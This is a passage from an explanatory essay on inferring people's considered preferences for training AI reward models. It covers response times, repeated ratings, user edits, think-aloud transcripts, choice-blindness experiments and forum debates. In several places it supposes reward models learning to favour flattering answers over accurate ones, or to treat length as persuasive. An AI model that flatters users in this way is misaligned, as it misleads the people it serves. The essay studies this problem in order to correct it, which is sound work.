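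Reward models rarely get several ratings of the same pair, so the learner has to estimate the average time for each pair, and mistakes in that estimate distort v. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training objective that limits the damage. It minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where t is the estimated average time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the preference, and r is the improved estimate. If t is too high by δ, the expression in brackets changes by δ × (r₀ − r), which is close to zero when the rough estimate is good. They prove that, when rewards are linear in an answer's features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the preferences, while theirs grows far more slowly.

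*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a rater's quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same rater's slower ones. The method ranks each rater's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater chose more quickly.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) deals with anonymous raters who disagree. Suppose 75% of raters prefer a flattering answer by 0.5 and 25% prefer a plain one by 2. The flattering answer wins 55% of the votes, but on average raters prefer the plain one by 0.125. Response times can reveal this when choices alone can't, because raters who prefer the plain answer take about half as long to decide. The method works even if each rater makes only one choice, as long as all raters are equally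 cautious.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a model to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without being retrained for that person. They compared versions with and without response times.

| Work | Data | Times | Result compared with choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Real images and prompts, simulated choices | Simulated | Lower error |
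| Kaufmann and colleagues | Artificial comparisons | Simulated | Same accuracy from 61–83% of the data |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Chatbot answers, 227 crowdworkers | Real | Poor results |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money now or later, 98 people, 13,793 choices | Real | Similarity to the target of 0.998, up from about 0.993 |
| Sun and colleagues | Artificial choices by an unfamiliar type of person | Simulated | 87.5% accuracy, up from 69.4% |
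| Sun and colleagues | Gambles over snacks, 42 people, some held back as unfamiliar | Real | 70.5% accuracy, up from 63.1% |

The simulated gains show that the methods work if people decide roughly as the model assumes. Among the real data, the snack experiment gives the clearest gain, although the improvement was 2.4 points with only 4 examples from each new person instead of 16. Echenique and colleagues' gain is small because choices alone already came very close to the target (a similarity of 1 is perfect). They also calculated the target from each participant's choices, so the test has no independent measure of what people valued.

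The one test of response times on real comparisons of chatbot answers failed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest it failed because the crowdworkers also had to state how strong their preferences were, rate several qualities and justify their ratings, which may have added to the recorded times. Agreement between raters was a better signal of preference strength. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how far four raters agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher on a separate benchmark.

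None of these researchers checked whether people later stood by their quick choices. With unlimited data from the rater with the head start, the formula gives v = −0.09/0.82 = −0.11, a slight preference for flattery, when the true value is 0.5 in the opposite direction. Using choices alone would give −0.09, so including response times slightly increases the error.

### What else takes time

In the first table, a strong preference saves the rater about two seconds. Reading two long chatbot answers can take two minutes, so a small difference in reading speed would outweigh that saving. A rater may also be quick because they skimmed the answers or clicked before reaching the second one. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known in their main analysis and show that their method tolerates small errors in it. But they note that reading time for text may depend on what the text says.

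People may also take longer because a question is harder for them. An astronomer and a novice may care equally about accuracy, but the novice needs longer to find out which answer is accurate. If the learner treats slowness as a sign of indifference, it will infer that the novice cares less.

Raters also differ in their habits, and may speed up as they get bored or practised. Comparing each rater only with themselves, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, removes stable differences between people but not changes during a session. They also grouped comparisons by length when they used the crowdworkers' times, but the times still didn't help. Ranking the times limits the harm from long interruptions, because a ten-minute pause then counts only as the slowest response. The measured time also depends on whether the timer starts when the page loads or when both answers are visible.

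### Telling a strong preference from a snap reaction

When the same person makes similar choices that require little reading, response times can distinguish a strong preference from a weak one. When choices are repeated, response times can also help distinguish a real circular preference from noise. Comparing response times on two versions of a problem can suggest whether someone noticed a conflict. But response times can't distinguish a strong preference that the person endorses from a strong snap reaction, because both produce quick and fairly consistent answers.

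An experiment could do so by changing the answers and then asking again. Researchers would show raters pairs of short answers of equal length, one accurate and one containing an error, and add a compliment to one of them at random. Raters would choose in their own time. A day later, half of them, chosen at random, would see the pairs again with the relevant facts, plenty of time and their own verdicts on similar pairs. The other half would simply answer again, which would show how often people switch for no particular reason. The possibilities would look like this:

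| | Endorses accuracy | Endorses warmth | Snap reaction to praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pick | Quick | Quick | Quick |
| When the compliment moves to the other answer | Stays with the accurate answer | Follows the compliment | Follows the compliment |
| After facts and time to think | Keeps the pick | Keeps the pick | Often switches |

Moving the compliment shows what the rater is responding to, but only the second look shows whether the rater values warmth or regrets being swayed by praise.

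The researchers should also ask raters how sure they feel and time how long they take to reconsider. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, people answered reasoning problems twice. The answers they later changed had felt less right at first, and they spent about 20 seconds rethinking those, compared with 11 for the answers they kept. How quickly people began their first answer was only weakly related to how right it felt (a correlation of −0.17).

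Suppose raters in the proposed experiment reversed 40% of their quick picks for praise but only 5% of those for accuracy. A learner could then discount only the quick picks for praise in the rest of its data.

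## What do revisions and repeated ratings show?

Many systems already record people's second judgments, even though nobody planned them as an experiment. For example, a user changes a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, a writer edits a chatbot's draft, or a shopper returns a pair of shoes. Some labelling projects also slip old items into later batches to check whether people rate them the same way again.

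| Trace | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed vote | Both verdicts and the time between them, if the site keeps the old one | What the person learned in between |
| Edited answer | What the person would rather have had, word by word | Faults that were too much trouble to fix |
| Undone action, such as an unlike or a return | That the person took it back, and how soon | What the person wanted instead |
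| Repeat rating | A second verdict on something the person might never have looked at again | Whether the person remembered the first verdict |

Timing helps explain some revisions. Someone who unlikes a post after one second probably liked it by accident, while someone who unlikes it after a month may have fallen out with its author. But two different ratings of the same thing don't show that the person changed their mind.

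### Noise or change?

Suppose a rater compares a plain answer with a flattering one in 100 pairs, then judges the same pairs again a month later. The rater's standards stay the same, but every verdict has a 10% chance of being a slip, independently of the others. Two verdicts on a pair differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

So about 18 of the 100 verdicts will differ, even though the rater has not changed their mind. About 9 will switch from plain to flattering and about 9 from flattering to plain, because a slip is equally likely in either round.

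Now suppose 18 verdicts differ, with 15 going from flattering to plain and 3 from plain to flattering. If slips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so something has probably shifted. This is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs whose verdict stayed the same and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other.

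The test needs at least six changes to pass the usual 5% threshold, and if there are only six, all must go in the same direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of phrases such as "rather than" in research papers, two people labelled passages, with 80 hidden repeats each. One of the labels was "annoying". One person moved three repeats into that category and four out of it, which looks like noise. The other moved two in and none out, but two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Yet that second person had labelled 5.6% of one set of passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day, so there may have been a real shift that the repeats were too few to reveal.

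Opposite shifts can also cancel out. If the rater comes to want more accuracy in medical answers and more warmth in personal ones, the totals might still be 9 and 9, so it helps to run the test separately for each kind of question. Other patterns have no direction. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the job months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The labels followed much the same sequence each time but started one step apart, so a simple count of self-agreement would have made the expert look careless.

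A third rating shows whether a change lasts. If the 18 differences are all slips, about half of the third verdicts will match the first, because the slip was as likely to be in the first round as in the second. If the rater has really moved towards plain answers, nearly all of those 15 verdicts should stay the same in the third round.

### Why a real shift may not be a change of values

Suppose that, by the rater's own standards, the plain answer is better in all 100 pairs. At first the rater is new to the job, often misses errors in the flattering answers, and picks the wrong answer 16% of the time. After a month of practice, that falls to 4%. The expected changes are:

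- Flattering to plain: 0.16 × 0.96 ≈ 15%
- Plain to flattering: 0.84 × 0.04 ≈ 3%

That is the same 15 to 3 split, even though the rater's standards have not changed. Fatigue shifts verdicts in the opposite direction. If a rater's error rate rises from 4% when fresh to 16% when tired, 15 verdicts will change from plain to flattering and 3 from flattering to plain.

How a system should learn from changed ratings depends on why they changed. It should give more weight to the later verdicts of someone who has learned the task, and to the earlier verdicts of someone who has become tired. Changes caused by fatigue should disappear if the rater gives a third rating on another morning, when rested. A third rating won't distinguish practice from a new standard, since the effects of both last. To tell those apart, researchers could also ask the rater whether each answer contains an error. If the rater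 now catches errors they used to miss, practice is the more likely explanation.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people label the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling job, which is a suitable design for studying the effects of practice. A comparison group that waited just as long without doing the job would help separate the effects of practice from those of time.

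### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani and colleagues ran into all of these difficulties in their kidney study, in which people made 60 choices per session. The hypothetical patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. The six repeated pairs came up twice per session, with the patients and the facts in a new order so that people would not recognise them. Keswani and colleagues report an average gap of about 45 hours between sessions, which took 22 minutes on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and gave usable answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five.

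Some of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, Patient A would gain 15 years of life and Patient B only 10, but B was ahead on the other seven counts. In the hardest pairs, each patient was ahead on four of the eight.

The instability figure, 6–20% depending on the pair, is the average share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice. The chance that two of a person's answers differ is higher. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

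People's choices were less stable on pairs that were close calls for them, judging by the weights the researchers had inferred from their other choices. Their choices were also less stable when they took more factors into account, and somewhat less stable when they took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it depends on how people were deciding. But thinking longer didn't necessarily make choices less stable. In the drift-diffusion model, a close call takes longer and could go either way, so the difficulty of a pair could cause both the delay and the instability.

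The researchers also wanted to know whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often one session's model agreed with another's on 10,000 made-up pairs. Splitting people at the median for each kind of stability gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What they seemed to be doing |
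|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few factors and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more factors, then narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many factors in much the same way every time |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many factors, but changed how much each one mattered |

These labels are relative, because a median split puts about half of the people on the unstable side however stable everyone is. A model fitted to 60 choices will also vary by chance, even if the person decides the same way each time.

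An earlier, smaller kidney study gives an idea of how much. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) applied a fixed rule for choosing patients to the same pairs their participants had seen. Models fitted to different sessions of the rule's choices agreed only 88.6% of the time, although the rule never changed. The figure was 79.6% for different sessions with the same person and 73.4% for two different people. So model fitting could account for more than half of the apparent change within a person, but probably not all of it. In the larger study, agreement also fell slightly as sessions got further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which chance variation in the fitting would not explain.

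Instability made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable in both ways than in the group that was stable in both. With a single model trained on half of everybody's data, the gap was 5 points. Noise in people's choices could produce gaps like these. But noise alone would have kept the error constant over time, and for the doubly unstable group, models trained on one session usually got worse the further ahead they had to predict. This result is less surprising than it would be for people in general, since the researchers picked out this group partly because its members' models kept changing.

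The reasons for the changes remain unclear. People who relied on fewer factors over time may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what mattered most to them. The unstable groups may not have settled views yet, or may prefer to treat every patient as a new case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed, however many sessions there are, and that researchers will also need people's reasons.

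People who finished all five sessions rated how much each factor had influenced their choices. Their ratings were furthest from the inferred weights in the two groups with stable answers. Keswani and colleagues think these people named more factors than they used. A habit can make someone's choices consistent even if it isn't the standard they would give when asked.

### How often do people disagree with themselves?

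Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to come back for ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 52 of them in the main study. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and 86–88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. On all three contested pairs, answers that differed from a person's usual one took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), so they don't seem to come from people clicking through without reading.

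Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. People also change their film ratings. In 2009, Xavier Amatriain and colleagues had people rate the same films three times and found them more consistent about films they loved or hated than about middling ones.

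Even tasks that sound objective have this problem. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. Two of the four tasks were about attitudes (whether a text was offensive, and whether it was positive or negative) and two were about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, only a little more often than two different people gave the same label (66.7%). The items were ones that earlier labellers had disagreed about, so people would presumably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

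The result is close to the 74.5% from an earlier study of hate speech, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie et al., 2023). The researchers had expected people to be less consistent when the language changed between English and German, but didn't find that.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree by looking at both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency with themselves. Their idea was that if raters differ from one another but each is consistent, the question is probably a matter of opinion, and if raters also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or too hard. In the first test of this idea, two researchers read the items and classed them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relation to the agreement figures. However, the two researchers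 also agreed poorly with each other, so the test may be as much at fault as the idea.

Few developers could run even the simplest version of these checks on their data. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often labellers agreed with themselves. In most of those, labellers repeated the task in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answers. Two teams compared different gaps between the first and repeat labels, and both found that labellers were less consistent after longer gaps.

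Some tools use self-agreement to measure reliability. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes one that scores labellers on how well they agree with themselves and with others. That makes sense for catching people who click at random. In the kidney study, however, it would also lower the scores of the 55 people who weighed many factors the same way every session but wavered on close calls.

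### Estimating a stable answer

If slips are the problem, repeat labels can be used to correct for them. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's *primary label* as the one they would give most often if they judged an item again and again without remembering their earlier answers. Let p be the chance that any one label departs from it. When there are two possible labels, the same rater will contradict themselves at the rate

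r = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this gives the 18% from before. Researchers can observe r from repeat labels and solve for p:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled toxic or not toxic. The data included about 100,000 repeat labels, but rarely more than two by the same person on the same comment, so they pooled comments on which raters were similarly divided. In the pool where 55–60% of labels were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%.

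Take a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic. If s is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the observed 60% is made up of those who answered as usual and those on the other side who slipped:

0.6 = s × 0.824 + (1 − s) × 0.176

This gives s = 0.65, because slips move a vote towards an even split. Gordon and colleagues express the result as shares of all labels: 54% are primary labels of "toxic", 28% are primary labels of "not toxic", and 18% are slips. The calculation estimates how a group divides but doesn't identify who slipped.

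They used the method to estimate the best score any toxicity classifier could get. A classifier that always gave the majority verdict would get a perfect 1 on the usual test, but it got only 0.73 when scored against everyone's primary labels, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Correcting for slips raised that score only from 0.70 to 0.73, so most of the disagreement seems to be between people who hold different views.

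To check the method, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. These people departed from their most common label 10.1% of the time, close to the method's estimate of 11.2%. The correction also closed 27% of the gap between the majority-vote classifier's measured accuracy and its accuracy based on people's most common labels.

But a person's most common answer can still be a snap reaction. The hurried rater from the earlier example gives praise 2 extra points and picks the flattering answer 73% of the time. If this rater always rates in a hurry, the flattering answer is their primary label. The method would treat the other 27% of picks as slips, although those picks match the rater's considered standards. Gordon and colleagues designed the method to remove errors and passing inconsistencies, not a steady bias.

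### Learning from edits

An edit contains more information than a vote because it shows what the person wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two simple ways to use edits. Developers can train a model to imitate the edited text, or treat the edited text as the winner of a comparison with the original draft. The second method differs from ordinary RLHF because a person writes one of the two texts being compared.

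Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, try to put the preference behind an edit into words. Their system, CIPHER, works like this:

1. When a user asks for a text, CIPHER looks up similar past requests and the preferences it inferred from them, such as "informal, no closing".
2. A language model combines these into one description and writes a draft to match.
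3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are more than minimal, the language model writes a description of the preference that would best explain them, and CIPHER stores it for next time.

The user can read and correct the descriptions, which isn't possible with a reward model's scores. Looking up similar requests also matters, because people want different things in an email to a friend and a report to a manager. Versions that learned one preference for everything did worse at summaries than a system that learned nothing.

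Across 200 requests, the best versions of CIPHER cut the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. About half the time, the inferred description was closer to the right preference than to any alternative. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

However, the "user" in these tests was another language model, GPT-4, to which the researchers had assigned preferences such as bullet points or a playful style. In a small trial, three people also edited summaries, but the researchers assigned their preferences too. The experiments show that a system can partly recover a preference from edits when that preference drives the edits. They don't test whether people's everyday edits express standards they endorse. For example, someone may make an email to their boss more formal because the boss expects it, even though they dislike formal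 emails.

### What people never went back to

When the user hardly changes a draft, CIPHER stores the preference it used for that draft as correct. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because the language model, if asked to explain a nearly untouched draft, would infer that the user had no preferences. The rule suits their simulated user, which checked every draft against its assigned preference before deciding to leave it alone. A real person may send a draft unedited at the end of the workday because it is good enough. CIPHER would then reuse its guess in later drafts, which the same person might also send unedited.

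Boerstler and colleagues found unusually clear evidence that people leave inconsistent choices uncorrected. After each choice in their main study, a window told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any of the repeated pairs, yet on the contested pairs, 12–14% of their answers departed from their usual choice. A log of corrections would have contained almost none of these departures. Either people did not notice most of them or, on such close calls, they did not regard them as mistakes.

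When people rarely reconsider their votes, a standing vote is almost no evidence that the voter endorses it. Suppose people have cast 1,000 votes and would reverse 100 of them on a second look, but they look again at only one vote in ten, chosen at random. The log will show 10 reversals. Of the 990 votes that stand, people would still reverse 90, or 9%, compared with 10% before anyone looked again.

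People revisit the answers that caused them trouble, not a random sample of those they rated. A user who followed bad medical advice may return to change a thumbs-up, while a user who enjoyed harmless flattery has no reason to. A learner that ignored this selection would infer from the reversals that people reconsider their medical ratings but stand by their ratings of flattery.

Developers can avoid this by choosing past votes at random and asking the voters to judge those items again, and to judge some they never voted on, with the relevant facts and time to think.

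## Can records of deliberation be trusted?

Deliberation records are logs of the reasoning or discussion that came before a verdict. Researchers can use them to look for people's reasons as well as their choices. The records often show what people considered, but they are weaker evidence of what led people to their verdict, because people will give reasons for choices they never made and may agree with others just to avoid conflict.

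### Why reflection is hard to observe

Whether a rater endorses accuracy over warmth depends on what they would conclude on reflection. Most raters never reflect on most of their standards, so there is usually no deliberation to record, even for standards they would endorse. Asking them to reflect may give them a view they didn't have before.

People usually reflect silently. A rater who spends a minute comparing two answers about the Great Wall may be weighing honesty against kindness or replying to a text message, and the log records 60 seconds in both cases.

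Researchers record deliberation by having people think aloud while they work, asking them to write down their reasons after choosing, letting raters discuss cases they disagree about, or collecting arguments from public forums. Only thinking aloud captures the reasoning as it happens. Discussions and forums expose people to new arguments, but also to social pressure.

### Thinking aloud

Think-aloud studies used to be small because people had to code every transcript by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models for most of that work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the player had tried. The human coders took 8 hours and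 15 minutes to code 50 recordings, so all 4,947 usable ones would have taken them about 816 hours. The model took less than two hours and cost $74, but it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

The researchers also had 60 people play without being told to speak. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for those thinking aloud, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud slowed people down, from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds per problem. But the same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that speaking had changed how people reasoned. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that reached a similar conclusion.

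Transcripts are useful to a learner mainly because they can include considerations that the person raised and then dropped. If a rater says "that's friendly, but is it true?" and picks the friendly answer anyway, the transcript shows that the rater thought about accuracy, which the choice alone would not show.

But the learner can infer little from silence in a transcript. The researchers had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because the player had said nothing relevant, even though a program prompted quiet players to speak. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to narrate. A rater can say "you can't see it from the Moon" as soon as the thought occurs, but may be unable to describe what makes an answer sound cold.

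### What people cannot report

Written reasons are easier to collect, and they give some information about how people reached an answer. Beauvais (2024) had people solve reasoning problems with and without time pressure, then justify each answer with no time limit. In two of three tasks, people who had answered correctly were more likely to give a sound justification if they'd had time to deliberate. A poor justification is therefore some evidence of a quick answer, but a good one is weaker evidence of deliberation, because people could have worked it out while writing.

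The best-known case against trusting such reasons is a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who later ran the jam and poster studies. In one experiment, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one (recounted in Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people talked about differences between the stockings.

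Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the modern think-aloud method, replied that Nisbett and Wilson should have asked people to report their thoughts, not explain their choices. People can report the thoughts that pass through their attention, most reliably as the thoughts occur. If someone asks them afterwards why they chose, they may have forgotten those thoughts, or may never have had any that answer the question. They then offer a plausible theory of why a person would choose those stockings.

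This is a good reason to prefer transcripts to explanations. A transcript is fairly good evidence that a person considered something, but it does little to rule out other influences. Presumably nobody in the stocking experiment thought "this one is on the right", so thinking aloud would not have revealed the effect of position either. Similarly, a compliment could sway a rater who never thinks about it.

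### Explaining a choice one never made

The stocking experiment showed that people in general were wrong about their reasons, but not that any particular person was. One shopper may really have liked the knit of the pair on the right. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) looked for the error in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

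People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Counting every sign of suspicion, including those in an interview afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. Some people justified the choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fit only the face they had really picked. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones. Johansson and colleagues use the term *choice blindness* for the failure to notice a swap.

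People noticed more swaps when they could study the faces for as long as they liked, but even then they caught no more than 27% of them immediately.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice changes to their recorded moral views, which they may treat with more care than their judgments of strangers' faces. In a park, 160 people rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come off the page, reversing the meaning of two statements. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", while the person's rating was unchanged.

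People spotted 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed controversies immediately. Overall, 69% of people missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when that rating was at the end of the scale.

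Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be more flexible about hard questions than a rating implies, which is plausible for someone who can see both sides of the argument over surveillance. They don't conclude that half of these people had no real moral opinions. For a learner, though, this flexibility means that a fluent defence of a position may show only that the person is *able* to defend it.

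Wu tried the trick on chatbot ratings. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. People objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

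The 9% detection rate may understate how often raters noticed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had selected. Some people who didn't object still gave reasons that fit their original choice, and nine who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

### Did they really not notice?

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people usually notice when their choice has been swapped but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of the choices. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the swapped pairs.

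| Experiment | What the researchers switched | Noticed at once | Noticed at once or reported later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral controversies | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Wu | Chatbot answers | 9% | No figure per swap, but 40% of people showed some awareness |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs | 56.4% | 92.1% |

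Most people had probably noticed the swaps at the time. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had widened even at swaps they didn't mention. Once they knew about the trick, they might have worked out some of the swaps by looking for pictures they didn't much like, but they wrongly picked out only about 3% of the unswapped pairs.

The experiment was also easier than the earlier ones in some ways. The wrong photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds before participants had to speak, and after several swaps they became more willing to object. At the first swap, only 10 of the 41 participants said anything, though 31 identified it later.

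This is encouraging about self-knowledge, but it does little to show that written reasons are reliable. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. Whether raters miss a mistake or notice it and play along, the learner receives a confident explanation of a preference the rater never expressed.

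Real rating sites don't normally swap people's answers, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how many ordinary explanations are false. But they show that a detailed, confident explanation can be false. A developer could estimate how common the problem is on a particular site by swapping a few answers, with the raters' consent to some deception, and counting how many explanations defend an answer the rater didn't give.

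### When asking creates the preference

An explanation that was false when the person gave it can become true. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored preference, so they form one when asked. That preference depends partly on the question, as when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

Choice-blindness experiments provide some direct evidence of this. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people can come to like an option more after an experimenter leads them to believe they chose it. Wu cites a study in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

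Suppose a rater picks the flattering answer without much thought. When the site prompts for a reason, they can easily write "It was encouraging." The next time they see an encouraging answer, they may remember having said that encouragement matters and choose accordingly. After fifty comparisons, their choices and reasons are consistent, partly because the site kept prompting for reasons. Asking for reasons can also make choices worse, as Wilson's poster study suggests.

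A person might still endorse a constructed preference, but a different question might have led to a different one. Researchers can measure the effect of asking for reasons by asking a random half of raters for them, then later giving everyone the same new comparisons without asking for any. If the two halves choose differently, the request for reasons changed what people chose, and researchers can't treat the explanations as simple reports of preferences people already had.

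### Raters who argue with one another

Discussion exposes people to arguments they hadn't thought of, which solitary reflection often doesn't. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers to label short texts. One task was to judge whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The other was to judge, using an official definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

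The workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and the groups discussed the disputed texts in a chat window. Afterwards each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

On the factual task, workers became significantly more accurate after discussing the cases. Two small comparison groups, of 24 and 26 people, did not improve. One only reconsidered their answers, and the other also learned how people had disagreed but couldn't discuss it. This suggests that the arguments improved accuracy. However, the researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy scores, so part of the gain could have come from workers choosing that answer for cases they would otherwise have got wrong.

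Workers were less likely to settle a dispute if they thought it came from personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. So if raters still disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be after hearing one another out, a learner can infer that the disagreement probably isn't due to someone missing a fact.

When a group does agree, the learner has to determine whether the dissenter was persuaded or gave in. Schaekermann and colleagues tested for groupthink by checking how 136 disputes with a two-to-one split had ended. The majority's view prevailed in about half of them, which they took as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes disputes that the group never settled. The test would have come out the same if the majority had won 68 disputes, the minority had won 8 and 60 had gone unsettled, and most people would suspect pressure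 in that case.

The payments also rewarded agreement. Workers earned a dollar for each stage of about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for every disputed case on which the whole group voted for the correct answer. A lone dissenter who thought the other two would not change their votes could expect to earn the bonus only by joining them. The researchers ultimately paid the bonus to every group that agreed on a label, because few of the cases had an expert answer.

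Other results suggest that pressure alone doesn't explain why groups agreed. Votes were private, and groups of three settled fewer disputes than pairs did, though a lone dissenter should have felt more pressure in a group of three. When one member wrote much more than the others, groups were more likely to agree and, among settled cases with a known answer, more often right. That member may have had the better argument rather than browbeaten the others. It seems fair to treat the gain in accuracy on factual questions as real and to be more doubtful about agreement on matters of taste, where nobody can check whether the dissenter should have held out.

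### Changing one's mind in public

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, comes closer to recording unpaid reflection. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains how and why. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions.

The delta is valuable because it connects a change of view to a particular argument. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that an observer can't directly infer which argument persuaded someone unless that person says so. Posters also didn't award deltas automatically. In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 70% awarded none, even though they had come to the site to have their views tested.

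Those posters may not have considered every argument they were given. In discussions with ten or more challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Later challengers may have had only weaker arguments left, or the poster may have stopped reading. Winning replies also tended to be longer. When two replies had similar wording, the longer one won about 60% of the time. Longer replies may contain better reasons, but a learner trained on deltas could easily come to treat length itself as what persuades people on reflection.

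Tan and colleagues make no causal claims about what persuades people, and they note that people elsewhere may be less open-minded. The deltas also don't show whether a change of view lasted beyond the thread. A poster who awards one is also performing for an audience, on a site where changing one's mind is admired.

### The appeal of looking thoughtful

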